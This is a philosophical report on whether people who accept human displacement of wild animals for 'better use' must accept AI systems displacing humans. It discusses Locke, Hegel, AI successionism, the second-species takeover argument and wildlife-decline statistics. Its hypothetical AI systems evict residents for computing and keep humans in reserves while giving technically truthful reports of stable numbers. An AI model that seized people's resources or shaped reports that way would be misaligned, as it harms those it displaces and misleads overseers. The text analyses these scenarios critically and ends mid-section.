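# Does displacing wild animals commit humans to accepting displacement by AI?

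## The better-use principle and the argument from animals to humans

Humans have taken over much of the land that wild animals once lived on and turned it into fields, pasture, roads and towns. People who defend a particular conversion often point to what the land now yields. They might say, for example, that a drained marsh that once fed some herons now houses several hundred families, who get more out of it than the herons did. If AI systems some day make more of land, energy and matter than humans can, the same reasoning would seem to justify clearing the families' homes to make room for AI. Whether someone who accepts the first conversion must accept the second depends largely on what they commit themselves to when they approve of draining the marsh.

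Displacement here means depriving beings of the place or resources they live on, whether they die, move or fail to reproduce. The definition is deliberately wide. It covers the marsh animals that die under the excavators as well as those that may fly to the next marsh, find it full and raise no young, because both groups have lost the place where they lived.

In a hypothetical case, a growing town drains the marsh at its edge and builds six hundred houses there. Nobody compensates the herons and frogs, and nobody could have asked them. When a few residents object, the council replies that the site is worth far more as housing. Two generations later, a group of AI systems wants the same site for computing because it is flat and lies near a river and a power line. The systems correctly calculate that the site will produce more value with processors on it than with people on it, and they clear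 the houses. Some of the residents find somewhere else to live. The systems must be acting for themselves in this case, because if the computing served human customers, some humans would be displacing others, and there are courts and compensation schemes for that.

### What the principle permits

The council assumes what this report calls the better-use principle, that a party may take a resource from its present users without their consent if the party will produce more value with it. The principle doesn't require the party to compensate them. It also gives no one a lasting title, since a party that takes land on these grounds has no defence against a still better user. The principle has a large gap, because it doesn't specify what counts as value or who measures it.

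People who talk of putting land to better use often have some other justification in mind. If the families would otherwise sleep in the street, the council can appeal to their need, and the appeal might succeed even if housing them produced less value than the marsh did. But need no longer justifies building once everyone has a home, whereas the better-use principle would also justify a golf course if it produced enough value. The council may also hold a deed to the marsh, but a deed settles disputes among parties whom the law recognises, and it protects owners even if they use the land badly or leave it idle. Finally, the council was able to drain the marsh because herons cannot stop excavators, but that power does not justify the draining. The better-use principle does not support a stronger party that would make worse use of the land.

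### Locke on waste land

The best-known source of the idea is John Locke's *Second Treatise* of 1689. Locke believed that God had given the world to mankind in common, and he argued that people could come to own parts of it through labour. In his view, a man owns his person and his work, so when he gathers acorns or ploughs a field, he mixes something of his own with what was common, and the result becomes his without everyone else's consent. Locke called land without tillage, pasture or planting "waste", and he put its benefit at "little more than nothing".

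Locke supported this with estimates of what land yields. He first put the yield of an acre of enclosed, cultivated land at ten times that of an equally rich acre lying in common, then revised this to nearer a hundred. Even at ten to one, he argued, someone who lives as well from ten enclosed acres as he could have from a hundred wild ones gives ninety acres to mankind. He valued the yearly benefit from an acre of English wheat land at five pounds, and that from an acre of the same natural quality in America at perhaps less than a penny. He reached the American figure by asking what all the profit an Indian got from the acre would come to if it "were to be valued, and sold here", in England. This method values the present user's way of life at the newcomer's market prices. It would give no higher a value to a heron's use of a marsh, or to people's use of a town if AI systems did the valuing.

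Locke's doctrine is much narrower than the better-use principle, though. He let a man take from the common where "enough, and as good" remained for others, and only as much as he could use before it spoiled. Where people had agreed to keep land in common under their country's law, nobody could enclose part of it without the others' consent. And once a man had improved a piece of ground, others "ought not to meddle" with it, even if they could use it more productively. By these rules the townspeople could refuse the AI systems, since they or their parents had built on the land and that labour gave them title.

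The herons get no such protection, because Locke counts beasts, along with wild fruit, among the things that belong to mankind in common. He can therefore approve of the draining and condemn the clearing, but his approval of the draining depends on a divine grant of the Earth to humans. A secular reader who rejects the grant must explain why leaving the herons without a marsh does not break the rule about leaving enough and as good for others. Locke also says that God gave the world to "the Industrious and Rational", a description that AI systems might one day fit better than human farmers do. Without the grant, the limits and the respect for existing improvements, Locke's argument reduces to a comparison of yields, which is the better-use principle.

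### The argument in premises

The argument from animals to humans, or consistency argument, runs as follows.

1. Humans displace wild animals on a large scale.
2. Those who approve of this rely on the better-use principle.
3. The better-use principle contains no reference to species.
4. Advanced AI systems could use the same land, energy and matter better than humans do.
5. So those who approve of displacing animals for better use must accept that AI systems may displace humans for better use.

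Someone who accepts the conclusion accepts that the displacement would be permissible, but could still hope it never happens and even work to prevent it. The argument applies only to people who approve of what humans do to animals. It gives no reason to think that displacing humans is permissible, so anyone who thinks the council wronged the herons isn't committed to its conclusion.

The first premise is a matter of record. The fourth is a claim about what AI could become, and it also rests on an assumption about value. If the systems on the cleared site feel nothing and care about nothing, it is hard to see for whom computing is a better use of the site. Some philosophers take seriously the possibility that AI systems could feel and care about things. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review of three books on the moral claims of animals and machines, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong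 (2025) call it "not unreasonable" to predict that AI systems will soon equal or surpass humans in conscious practical deliberation.

The second premise, as stated, looks weakest. A farmer who clears a wood may be relying on need, legal ownership, or an unexamined conviction that humans come first. The third premise is true of the principle's wording, but that wording may leave out something its users take for granted. A defender of the council can reply that she always meant value for persons, and that nobody clears an inhabited street on the same terms as they drain a marsh.

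Stating her protest precisely takes two terms, moral standing and moral status. A being has moral standing if it counts morally in its own right, to any degree. Schwitzgebel explains in *Superhuman Moral Standing* that our interests deserve consideration for our own sakes, not just as means to ends. A heron plausibly has moral standing, while an excavator doesn't. Moral status is how much, or in what way, a being with moral standing counts compared with others. (Schwitzgebel uses "moral standing" for both.) He reports that most philosophers think nothing ranks above a human, though he doubts that the ranking must stop there. If most philosophers are right, taking a home from a human is more serious than taking a marsh from a heron, even when the gain is the same.

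A side constraint, a term from the philosopher Robert Nozick, is a limit on how others may treat a being, and it holds even when violating it would do more good. Suppose that persons have a side constraint against forcible removal from their homes and that herons have none. The better-use principle then applies to the marsh but not to the houses, and anyone who believes this can approve of draining the marsh without accepting the clearing of the houses. They must still explain what it is about persons that creates the constraint. Intelligence is a traditional answer, but it is hard to use against a claimant that is more intelligent than humans. The writer Meghan O'Gieblyn, quoted in Vox's *What if AI treats humans the way we treat animals?*, observes that people faced with clever machines are retreating from this answer and now place what is special about humans in emotion and perception,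 which they share with animals.

### Predicting and justifying

Most writers on AI who compare humans with displaced animals are making a forecast. Their reasoning is called the second species argument, and AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a 2024 wiki entry whose primary author is Katja Grace, sets it out in steps. Humans dominate other animals, and tend to win any conflict with them over land, because of superior cognitive abilities. AI will become the "species" with the best such abilities. Humans will then lose control over the future, and the future will lose most of its value. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sums up the argument as advice that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans, though he admits that the logic is far from airtight.

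The same entry lists objections to the forecast. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths but have not dominated them in any obvious sense. A calculator is better at arithmetic than any human but has no power over anyone. Human dominance may also owe more to culture, the knowledge that people pass on to each other, than to individual intelligence. These doubts are sensible, but they barely affect the consistency argument, which concerns what a stronger being would be justified in doing. That argument would matter just as much if the stronger being turned out to be gentle and displaced no one. Someone can also be sure that powerful AI will displace humans and still believe that this would be wrong.

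The closest published argument to the one about land uses aliens instead of AI. Southan's *Why An Alien Invasion Is No Argument For Animal Rights* (2015) starts from a thought experiment that animal advocates use against meat-eaters, in which cleverer and stronger aliens arrive, see how humans treat animals, and treat humans the same way. Southan changes the aliens to vegans who refuse to farm humans. They can still take all the plant food from shops and fields, replace human buildings with their own, evict people without compensation, and fence out or poison those who come back. Human starvation would be a foreseen side effect. Southan argues that vegan ethics gives no grounds for objecting to these aliens, since vegan humans also live off cleared land.

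Southan concludes bleakly that humans cannot consistently apply the Golden Rule to other animals and that, where resources are limited, they have little choice but to dominate. He ends by hoping that the aliens will not be like us, which is a hope about how they will behave. The consistency argument requires less than the Golden Rule does. It requires people only to apply their own principle when somebody else benefits from it, not to treat herons as they themselves would wish to be treated. Southan also calls the thought experiment "something of a cheat" because it puts humans in the animals' place while leaving them their human minds, and a human who faces eviction can suffer a kind of dread that a farm animal cannot. This objection carries over to AI.

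### Who argues for AI succession

Some technologists now hold that AI should take over from humans, a view called successionism. *Alignment and succession*, an essay against this view on the blog No Set Gauge, distinguishes two versions. Control successionism is the view that human judgement should no longer steer the future. The experiential version holds that a universe with no humans, in which only AI systems had experiences, could be better than a human one. The difference matters for displacement because people who gave up control might still keep their towns.

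The closest argument to the better-use principle in this debate comes from Daniel Faggella, a market researcher who promotes what he calls a "Worthy Successor". In *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, Sigal Samuel reports his keynote at an invitation-only symposium in New York, attended by people from several major AI laboratories. Faggella described consciousness as a flame that humanity currently carries, and suggested that if humans are not its best carrier and AI could spread it much further, we should let it. The notes to *Joscha Bach*, the last of six episodes on the theme in his interview series, refer to posthuman intelligences that "deserve to steer the future". On this view, the successor's claim to the future is justified because it would do more with what humans now hold.

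Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in 2025, argues for succession differently. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave a four-step forecast: no single authority or consensus runs the world; researchers will discover how intelligence works; they will not stop at the human level; and over time the most intelligent things will gain resources and power. Sutton warned humans against feeling entitled because "we are here first", but he also wanted any change to be voluntary. That condition conflicts with the better-use principle, which does not require consent. Elsewhere he has sounded less concerned about consent. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, which excerpts a 2025 press article, reports him asking why an AI that became smarter than people, and so could become more powerful, shouldn't do so. Asked whether he would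 be at peace with AI systems wiping out humanity, he began by denying that there is "anything sacred about human DNA".

Elon Musk, who once opposed such views, wrote in October 2026 that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system and is then no longer needed. Torres (2026) reproduces the post in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* and notes that many readers took it as an endorsement of replacement. Torres (2026) objects to the label in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, pointing out that many people who reject AI successors still want posthumans to supplant the present species, as long as they themselves are transformed into those posthumans. People who stayed biological might have no more say in that than the townspeople had.

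Opponents have also become more vocal. Kulveit (2025), in *The memetics of AI successionism*, calls successionist ideologies "both false and dangerous" and suggests that they spread because they relieve the discomfort of people who build a technology they fear. This may be true of those people, but it cannot refute the consistency argument, which someone with no stake in AI could make. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, criticizes the milder proposal of "handover", under which humans survive and a benevolent AI directs their future, and asks what role the consent of most of humanity plays in it.

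That dispute reached the heads of the AI companies in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, described a debate over whether humans should willingly step aside. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026), Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against a "handover" of society or a loss of "agency and control". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied favouring any such surrender. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him as ruling out any sacrifice of self-determination or legitimacy "at the altar of efficiency or security". Amodei was talking about government, but his statement would also rule out the better-use principle entirely wherever self-determination is at stake.

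*Alignment and succession* takes the refusal furthest. It proposes "a certain territoriality", under which people may keep their slice of the universe without proving that they are its best users, and need not apologize for the fact that their carbon atoms "could be used for something else". One reader replied that AI systems could adopt the same attitude and claim everything within reach. This objection works if territoriality permits taking new territory. It is weaker if territoriality only permits keeping what one already occupies, but then the herons also have a claim to the marsh, since they were there before the town.

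## How much wild animal life and habitat humans have displaced

The consistency argument's first premise is that humans displace wild animals on a large scale. Nobody has measured displacement directly. Researchers have estimated the total mass of the world's wild mammals, tracked the sizes of animal populations and mapped farmland, and a few have estimated how many animals die when farmers clear land. The most quoted figures describe how far wild animals have declined, but much of that decline comes from hunting. People who kill a whale for its oil do not take over its habitat and put it to better use. The figures on land are quoted less often but support the premise more directly.

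### Weighing the mammals

*The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon, Ramot and colleagues, 2025), from Ron Milo's laboratory at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel, gives the estimate covering the longest period. It reconstructs biomass, the combined weight of all the living members of a group. Weight roughly tracks how much food and land the animals need, whereas small, numerous animals such as mice would dominate a simple count.

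The team had extensive population records for humans and livestock, and modelled whales, seals and other marine mammals from population estimates and catch records. For wild land mammals, Pinnock (2025) reports in *New research highlights dramatic decline in global biomass of wild mammals* that the team had historical population estimates for just 37 large species out of about 6,400. They assumed that the total biomass of the other species was the same in 1850 as it is now. The results below are rounded and in millions of tonnes.

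| Group | 1850 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Wild land mammals | 50 | 20 |
| Wild marine mammals | 130 | 40 |
| All wild mammals | 200 | 60 |
| Humans | 50 | 420 |
| Humans and domesticated mammals | 200 | 1,100 |

Reports of the study give different figures for the fall in wild mammals' total mass. The study's summary gives a decline of more than twofold, which Nature Asia's *Human movement surpasses that of all land animals* (2025) reports as "more than half". The Weizmann Institute's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025) gives about 70 percent for land and sea together, which follows from the rounded totals of 200 and 60 million tonnes, but the study's summary gives 70 percent only for marine mammals. Land mammals alone fell from 50 to 20 million tonnes, and this 60 percent decline is the most relevant figure for fields and towns.

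The estimate for wild land mammals alive today is also the least certain. *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* (Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper from the same laboratory, gives a range of 13 to 38 million tonnes. Critics who extrapolated from local population densities estimated 55 million tonnes for just 158 species. In *Reply to Santini et al* (Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), the Weizmann team answered that the critics' method implies unreasonably large populations and that ten species account for about 85 percent of the critics' total.

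The dispute also affects the estimated decline since 1850. Suppose land mammals today weigh 38 million tonnes instead of 20 million, and the extra 18 million belongs to species without historical records. The 2025 study assumes that the weight of those species has not changed, so the 1850 figure must also rise by 18 million tonnes. The decline is then from 68 to 38 million tonnes, which is 44 percent instead of 60, although the loss is still 30 million tonnes. If small mammals have declined too, the loss is larger than the study's assumption implies.

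The assumption also means that the entire estimated loss on land since 1850 comes from the 37 recorded species. According to the Weizmann Institute, African elephants in 1850 weighed roughly as much as all wild land mammals do today, or some 20 million tonnes. Rosenberg and colleagues put the African savannah elephant at about 6 percent of the present total, or little more than one million tonnes. On these figures, elephants account for more than half of that loss. Farmers took much of the elephants' range and ivory hunters shot many of the animals, but the tonnages don't separate the losses due to each.

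The cause is clearer at sea. Marine mammals make up about three-quarters of the total loss, and Milo attributes their collapse to industrial hunting, mainly in the mid-twentieth century. Marine mammal biomass began to recover when the International Whaling Commission stopped commercial hunting of the great whales in 1986, as Nautilus' *Humans Have Upended the World's Balance of Mammals* (2025) describes. The recovery was possible because the whales' habitat was still there, whereas elephants whose range has become farmland can't recover in the same way.

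According to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025), humans make up 36 percent of mammal biomass, livestock and pets 59 percent, and wild mammals 5 percent. The world's dogs weigh about as much as all its wild land mammals. These shares mostly reflect how much humans and cattle have multiplied. If wild mammals still weighed the 200 million tonnes they did in 1850, their share today would be only about 15 percent. Cattle also have not replaced wild animals kilo for kilo. Synthetic fertilizer, fossil fuels and better crop varieties let the land support a much greater mass of mammals than before.

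Measuring from 1850 leaves out earlier losses. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that wild mammals had about ten times their present biomass before the extinctions of large animals that began around 50,000 years ago. Estimates for that period are uncertain, and *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* criticizes journalists and campaigners for ignoring this.

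### What a 73 percent average decline means

The Living Planet Index, published by the conservation organization WWF with the Zoological Society of London, covers mammals, birds, fish, reptiles and amphibians. WWF's *Living Planet Report 2026* gives an average decline of 73 percent between 1970 and 2022. Newspapers have regularly misreported such figures as the share of the world's wildlife that has gone.

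The index tracks populations, each of which is one species in one area, so the elephants of Tanzania and those of South Africa count separately. Researchers calculate how much each population's size has changed, then average the changes. Suppose the index covered only the frogs of two marshes. The larger population was 100,000 in both 1970 and 2022, so its ratio is 1.0. The smaller fell from 1,000 to 73, so its ratio is 0.073. The index uses a geometric mean, which for two populations is the square root of the product of their ratios. Here that is 0.27, an average decline of 73 percent, even though the total number of frogs fell by less than 1 percent.

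The average can also make a loss look too small. Our World in Data's *Living Planet Index* (2022) includes real counts of black rhinos, which fell from 3,795 to 160 in Tanzania between 1980 and 2017 and rose from 30 to 50 in Botswana. The geometric mean for the two countries is a decline of 74 percent, but 95 percent of the rhinos had gone. (The actual index also gives some groups of animals more weight than others.)

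Of the 35,803 populations in the 2026 edition, exactly half were shrinking, 43 percent were growing and 7 percent were stable, according to Ritchie's *A 73% average decline in wildlife populations* (2026). The average decline is as large as 73 percent because the declines tend to be much steeper than the increases. The 2024 edition also found an average decline of 73 percent, but the regional figures changed considerably between the two. WWF's *Catastrophic 73% decline in the average size of global wildlife populations* (2024) gave declines of 35 percent for Europe and Central Asia and 76 percent for Africa, compared with 23 and 80 percent in the 2026 edition. The figures changed because the researchers added new populations to the data, which shifted the whole curve, and not because European wildlife recovered in two years.

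The average decline in the Living Planet Index depends heavily on which records are included and how much weight each one gets. Leaving out populations with less than ten years of data reduces the decline from 73 percent to 40. *The Diversity-Weighted Living Planet Index* (McRae, Deinet and Freeman, 2017) reports a decline of 58 percent up to 2012 when groups and regions with many species are given more weight, and only 20 percent when they are not. *Mathematical biases in the calculation of the Living Planet Index* (Toszogyova, Smyčka and Storch, 2024) describes an extreme case in which four records of a single viper population from the 1970s turned the index for Europe and northern Asia from a 72 percent rise into a 17 percent fall. The compilers have since dropped that population, but the figures for other groups still rely on a single population.

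Toszogyova and colleagues conclude that biologists need better measures, not that vertebrates are doing well. *The utility of the Living Planet Index as a policy tool* defends the index, arguing that a geometric mean responds at the first sign of decline, before species start to disappear. That makes the index useful as an early warning but poorly suited to counting animals. It also starts in 1970, so it misses earlier losses, which further weakens it as evidence for the premise about displacement. Our World in Data's *How does the Living Planet Index vary by region?* points out that Europeans had cleared most of their forests and expanded their farms well before then.

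### Separating lost habitat from hunting

Only some of the decline since 1970 is displacement. In *Halting predicted vertebrate declines requires tackling multiple drivers of biodiversity loss* (2026), Capdevila, O'Brien and colleagues tried to separate the causes. They sorted 3,129 of the population records behind the index by the threats reported in the original sources. Exploitation, which includes hunting and fishing, accounted for 31 percent of the records and habitat loss for 27 percent.

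Populations that faced only habitat loss shrank by an average of 0.4 percent a year, those that faced only exploitation by 0.9 percent, and those that faced only invasive species by 6 percent. Removing exploitation would have improved the typical trend among threatened populations by an estimated 82 percent, and removing habitat loss would have improved it by an estimated 17 percent. Neither change would have been enough to stop the decline.

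This makes habitat loss look like a fairly minor cause, but the estimates are very uncertain. For populations facing habitat loss alone, the 95 percent range runs from a 17 percent annual decline to a 19 percent annual increase. Population records also probably capture slow declines better than sudden ones, because few biologists keep surveying a wood after it has become a soy field.

### Land for farms, livestock and towns

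Farmland covers 4.8 billion hectares, more than a third of the world's land, according to the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Land statistics 2001–2023* (2025). About 1.6 billion hectares of this is cropland, and the rest is permanent meadow and pasture. Farms occupy 44 percent of the world's land excluding glaciers, deserts and other barren ground, according to Our World in Data's *Half of the world's habitable land is used for agriculture* (2024). A thousand years ago the share was below 4 percent.

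Buildings and roads take up very little land by comparison. The World Economic Forum's *50% of all land in the world is used to produce food* (2019) puts cities, towns, villages and roads together at about 1 percent of habitable land. A cattle ranch would therefore be a more typical example of displacement than six hundred houses on a marsh.

Pasture is harder to count as lost habitat than cropland, because grazing does not always remove wild animals. Rangelands, the open country where much of the world's livestock grazes, cover about half of all land, and FAO's *International Year of Rangelands and Pastoralists* describes them as home to unique biodiversity. An antelope may share a dry plain with a herder's goats, though it has less to eat than before, whereas few wild mammals can live in a wheat field. The extent of displacement is therefore greater than the cropland alone would suggest,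 but less than the full 44 percent.

Total farmland has shrunk by about 2 percent since 2001, because pasture contracted by 150 million hectares while cropland grew by about 80 million. Cropland grew by 75 million hectares in Africa and 25 million in South America, while it contracted in North America and parts of Europe. Fields that go out of use in North America don't provide habitat for animals displaced by new fields in Africa.

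Most farmland produces relatively little food for its area, so converting it may not have been a better use of the land, even by human standards. Livestock take up 80 percent of farmland, counting pasture and the cropland that grows their feed, but meat, dairy and farmed fish supply only 17 percent of the world's calories and 38 percent of its protein. Crops that people eat directly take up 16 percent of farmland and supply most of the rest. On average, a hectare of those crops yields about 24 times as many calories as a hectare used for livestock, and about eight times as much protein.

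Much pasture is too dry, steep or cold for crops, so these ratios do not mean that people could grow 24 times as much food on it. Many herders also have no other living. But if people ate more plants, they could get most of the same nourishment from far less land and leave much of the rest to wild animals. Down To Earth's *Expanding agricultural area no longer viable* reports an FAO finding that more than 60 percent of the world's 1.6 billion hectares of degraded land is agricultural, an area equal to about a fifth of all farmland.

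The better-use principle can still justify the ranch if the rancher counts the animals' use of the land as worth almost nothing, as Locke did with uncultivated land. Even a ranch that produces very little beef is then an improvement. A stricter version would compare the ranch with everything else people could do, including eating beans and leaving the plain alone, and much existing pasture would fail that test. Anyone who defends that pasture must then appeal to something other than better use, such as a taste for beef or a herder's livelihood, and that need adds to the doubts about the argument's second premise.

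### Counting the animals that clearing kills

Figures in tonnes and hectares don't show how many individual animals die. The best-known estimate of deaths from land clearing in Queensland, Australia, comes from a 2003 report for WWF Australia by the zoologist Harold Cogger and colleagues. They concluded that clearing native vegetation in the late 1990s killed about 100 million native mammals, birds and reptiles a year, most of them reptiles. They calculated this figure, rather than counting dead animals, by multiplying the area cleared each year by estimates of how many animals live on a hectare of such vegetation and assuming that practically all of them die.

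That last assumption sounds too strong, because birds and kangaroos can move elsewhere. The usual defence is that suitable habitat nearby already holds about as many animals as it can feed, so a newcomer either starves or pushes out a resident. If half the animals found room elsewhere, the toll would be nearer 50 million. The densities are also uncertain, and small lizards are so numerous that an error in their density would change the total more than any error about koalas. The total also excludes frogs and insects.

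The total also combines animals with very different life expectancies. Many small lizards live only a year or two, so a large part of those 100 million would have died soon anyway. Bulldozing also permanently removes the land where later generations would have lived. Death tolls don't include those generations, though the definition of displacement covers animals that fail to reproduce. How bad it is that these later generations never exist depends partly on whether their lives would have been worth living.

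### Regard for species and regard for animals

Counting extinctions gives a very different picture from counting deaths. Since the 1850s, marine mammals have lost about 70 percent of their biomass but only about 2 percent of their species. *Circling the drain*, a 2022 review of the extinction crisis, reports that slightly under 700 vertebrate species have been recorded as extinct, or extinct in the wild, in about 520 years. That is still very fast, and WWF estimates that the current extinction rate is 100 or more times the natural rate. The two counts differ because a species can survive the loss of nearly all its members, while a frog species that lives on a single hillside can go extinct with a few hundred deaths.

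*Reconstructing the degree of mammal defaunation throughout the Caatinga* compares the medium-sized and large mammals now living at 73 sites in the Caatinga, a region of dry forest in Brazil, with those that models predict lived there historically. Their combined weight at an average site has fallen from 390 kilograms to 90. Of the 51 species in the study, 37 have disappeared from more than half of their former range.

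In the Caatinga study, the sites with the most mammals left were in protected areas, which counts partly against the common criticism that people displace animals with little regard for them. Protected areas cover 17.6 percent of the world's land and inland waters and 8.4 percent of its oceans, according to the *Protected Planet Report 2024* from the UN Environment Programme and the International Union for Conservation of Nature, although some of them allow farming or fishing. Governments have thus set aside roughly half as much land for nature as farmers use. Some species are also recovering. Pilcher (2026), in *WWF Living Planet Report 2026 reveals "rational basis for hope"*, reports that the number of wild tigers has grown by more than 70 percent in 15 years, that many African elephant populations are stable or growing, and that green sea turtles are no longer listed as endangered.

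It is therefore unfair to say that humans treat tigers with "little regard." The phrase is much more accurate for a skink in Queensland or a heron in an ordinary marsh. Conservationists mostly protect species and places, so an animal benefits if it belongs to a rare species or happens to live in a protected area. Elsewhere, a common animal can lose its home without anyone having to show that the new use of the land is worth the loss.

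If AI systems treated humans with the same kind of regard that humans show wild animals, they might keep a healthy population of several million people in well-run reserves and clear the towns outside them. Humans would not go extinct, and the systems could truthfully report that human numbers in the reserves were stable or growing.

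## Whether a practice commits people to a principle, and the reply "you do it too"

The second premise of the consistency argument is that people who approve of displacing animals rely on the better-use principle. The scale of the displacement can't show that they do, because people often act for reasons they have never examined and sometimes do what they think is wrong. Those who put the argument more loosely skip this premise and say that humans displace animals, so humans cannot object when AI displaces them.

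The looser version does not distinguish between taking part in a practice, benefiting from it, approving of it and accepting a particular principle that justifies it. In the town, an excavator driver helped to drain the marsh because he needed the wages, though he disliked the job. A girl benefits because she grew up in one of the houses. Her neighbour thinks the council did nothing wrong, because families were sleeping in cars at the time. A councillor agrees, but because housing produces more value on the site than reeds do. Only the councillor accepts the better-use principle, so when the AI systems arrive with their correct calculation about processors, she is the only one whose own reasoning implies that they may have the site. To persuade the neighbour, the AI systems would have to show that their need is as serious as that of the families who were sleeping in cars.

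Even the councillor may not hold the principle in full. Suppose a widow lives alone in a five-bedroom house that a family of eight would get far more out of. If the councillor thinks the family may not simply move in, her principle is narrower, perhaps that people may take land from animals when they will use it better. (States do force owners to sell houses for roads and railways, but they pay.) The narrower principle doesn't cover AI systems taking land from people.

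In the *Philosophy of Right*, Hegel makes the strongest case against separating deeds from principles in this way. He argues that a criminal's act is the act of a rational being and therefore has something universal in it. The criminal "has laid down a law", which others may then apply to him. On this view the driver's private dislike of the job doesn't matter, because by digging he declared displacement permissible. But a single deed fits many laws. Draining the marsh could fit a law that lets better users take from worse ones, one that lets people take from animals, or one that lets homeless families take what they need. We would have to ask the driver for his reasons to find out which law he laid down, and the appeal to his deed was supposed to make that unnecessary.

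Surveys suggest that few people hold the species-neutral version. According to the Wildlife Management Institute's *America's Wildlife Values Report Released*, 28 percent of Americans are "traditionalists", who see wildlife as subordinate and think people should use it for human benefit, while 35 percent are "mutualists", who see wild animals as part of their extended social network. *The changing sociocultural context of wildlife conservation* uses a survey of 43,949 US residents from 2017 and 2018 and describes a shift from the traditionalist outlook towards the mutualist one. Mutualists are unlikely to accept the better-use principle. Traditionalists accept something similar, but their version is about human benefit, so it doesn't justify displacement by AI.

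Approval of environmental damage is also much rarer than participation in it. Earth4All's *Causing environmental damage should be a criminal offence* (2024) reports a poll in which 72 percent of people across 18 G20 countries wanted to make it a crime for leaders of governments or large businesses to permit serious damage to nature and climate. Most of them presumably eat food from cleared land. Some may care less than they say, since answering a poll requires no sacrifice, but a person who cares too little about a forest to change their diet has not thereby accepted a principle about who may take it.

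### Other grounds for converting habitat

People who defend clearing wild land have several arguments other than better use of the land, and AI systems could make some of the same arguments.

A farmer might clear half a hectare of forest because her children will otherwise go hungry. AI systems could also plead need, if losing power or space would harm them. But the farmer's plea succeeds only if her children's hunger counts for more than that of the forest's animals, and the systems' need would likewise have to outweigh that of the people already living in the houses. The systems could also copy themselves a thousand times overnight and then plead the copies' need, but few people would accept that plea from a couple who had ten children in order to claim a neighbour's field.

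Only part of what humans do is for subsistence. *Disentangling the numbers behind agriculture-driven tropical deforestation* (Pendrill, Gardner and colleagues, 2022) combined the best available estimates for 87 tropical and subtropical countries. Agriculture drove 90 to 99 percent of deforestation there between 2011 and 2015, but only 45 to 65 percent of the deforested land became productive farmland within a few years. Much of the rest involved speculative clearing, disputes over land tenure, plots that farmers soon abandoned, and fires that spread from farms into nearby forest. Incomplete farm records also explain part of the gap. Pasture accounted for about half of the clearing that led to production.

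These figures also weaken the case that people accept the better-use principle. A speculator who clears a forest and leaves the land idle has not put it to better use in any ordinary sense. His conduct is wrong under the principle, so it is poor evidence that he believes it.

Some people defend clearing by saying that they have no alternative, since everyone has to live somewhere and even a vegan diet takes land from animals, as Southan's story of the vegan aliens illustrates. AI systems could make the same point about computing, which takes up space and power wherever it happens. But this defence justifies only the least harmful option open to whoever uses it. The systems could build in a desert, or they could offer to pay the residents for their agreement, whereas the council could not ask the herons for consent.

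A third defence is that the council took nothing from anyone, because animals cannot own land. Hegel supplies a premise for this when he writes that in owning property "I place my will in an external thing". On this view, a creature without the right kind of will owns nothing, however long it has lived on the land. AI systems can't easily use this defence against residents who have wills and hold deeds. They would have to argue that true ownership requires some further capacity that humans lack.

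Hegel himself comes close to such a move within the human species. He allows the "heroes" who founded states and introduced agriculture to coerce people still living in what he regards as a state of nature, and he calls this coercion rightful. AI systems could claim the same right if they believed they were founding an order as far above human law as the state is above the state of nature. Also, even if the defence shows that herons own nothing, and so that draining the marsh was not theft, starving them could still be wrong for another reason.

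Locke relied on a divine grant to humans, so believers who cite it to defend the council can resist the AI systems without contradicting themselves. The systems could claim a grant of their own, but the residents would have as little reason to believe in it as a sceptic has to believe in Locke's. People could also appeal to loyalty to their own species, though AI systems might be loyal to one another too.

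Need and lack of alternatives are the grounds that AI systems could most easily invoke, but neither would entitle them to a site merely because they could use it better. The second premise is therefore true of some people who approve of habitat conversion but false of many others.

### "You do it too"

The systems might leave principles aside and answer the residents' protest by saying, "You did it to the herons." This reply is a tu quoque, Latin for "you too". Aikin (2008), in *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy*, gives the example of a father who smokes and tells his son not to, because smoking is unhealthy and addictive. The son replies that his father smokes too. That is true, but smoking is still unhealthy and addictive, so the father's advice is as sound as a non-smoker's would be.

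Moral complaints are similar. Suppose a man who has stolen bicycles for years finds his own bicycle stolen and shouts that stealing is wrong. He is right, and his past thefts don't entitle the new thief to his bicycle.

Aikin thinks the son's reply can still be relevant to whether he should take his father's word. If the father's habit shows that he doesn't believe his own warning, the warning is worth less as testimony. This holds only if the lapse is habitual and close in time to the advice, and the two people's circumstances are alike. A vegetarian who gives in once to a plate of ribs is weak-willed but not insincere. A father who sends a small child to bed at half past seven and stays up himself isn't applying a double standard, because small children need more sleep.

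The systems' reply meets these conditions poorly. The council, not the present residents, drained the marsh, and it did so two generations ago. Whether the circumstances are alike depends on whether a heron differs from a person in some way that matters, which is what the two sides disagree about. The residents also aren't asking anyone to take their word that losing a home is bad, since the systems can observe what eviction does to people.

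Aikin points out that hypocrisy can also be evidence that a rule is too hard to follow. If every farming society clears land, a rule against all displacement may demand too much. But people usually obey a rule against throwing their neighbours out of their homes, so this point gives little support to AI systems displacing humans.

Lumer (2011), in *Subjunctive Tu quoque Arguments*, describes the traditional view of these replies as "a legitimate request for coherentisation but not a good argument". This fits the residents, who owe the systems, or at least themselves, an account of how their views about the marsh and the houses fit together. They could point to a difference between the cases or concede that the council wronged the herons, and either way they can still object to the clearing.

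### Losing the standing to blame

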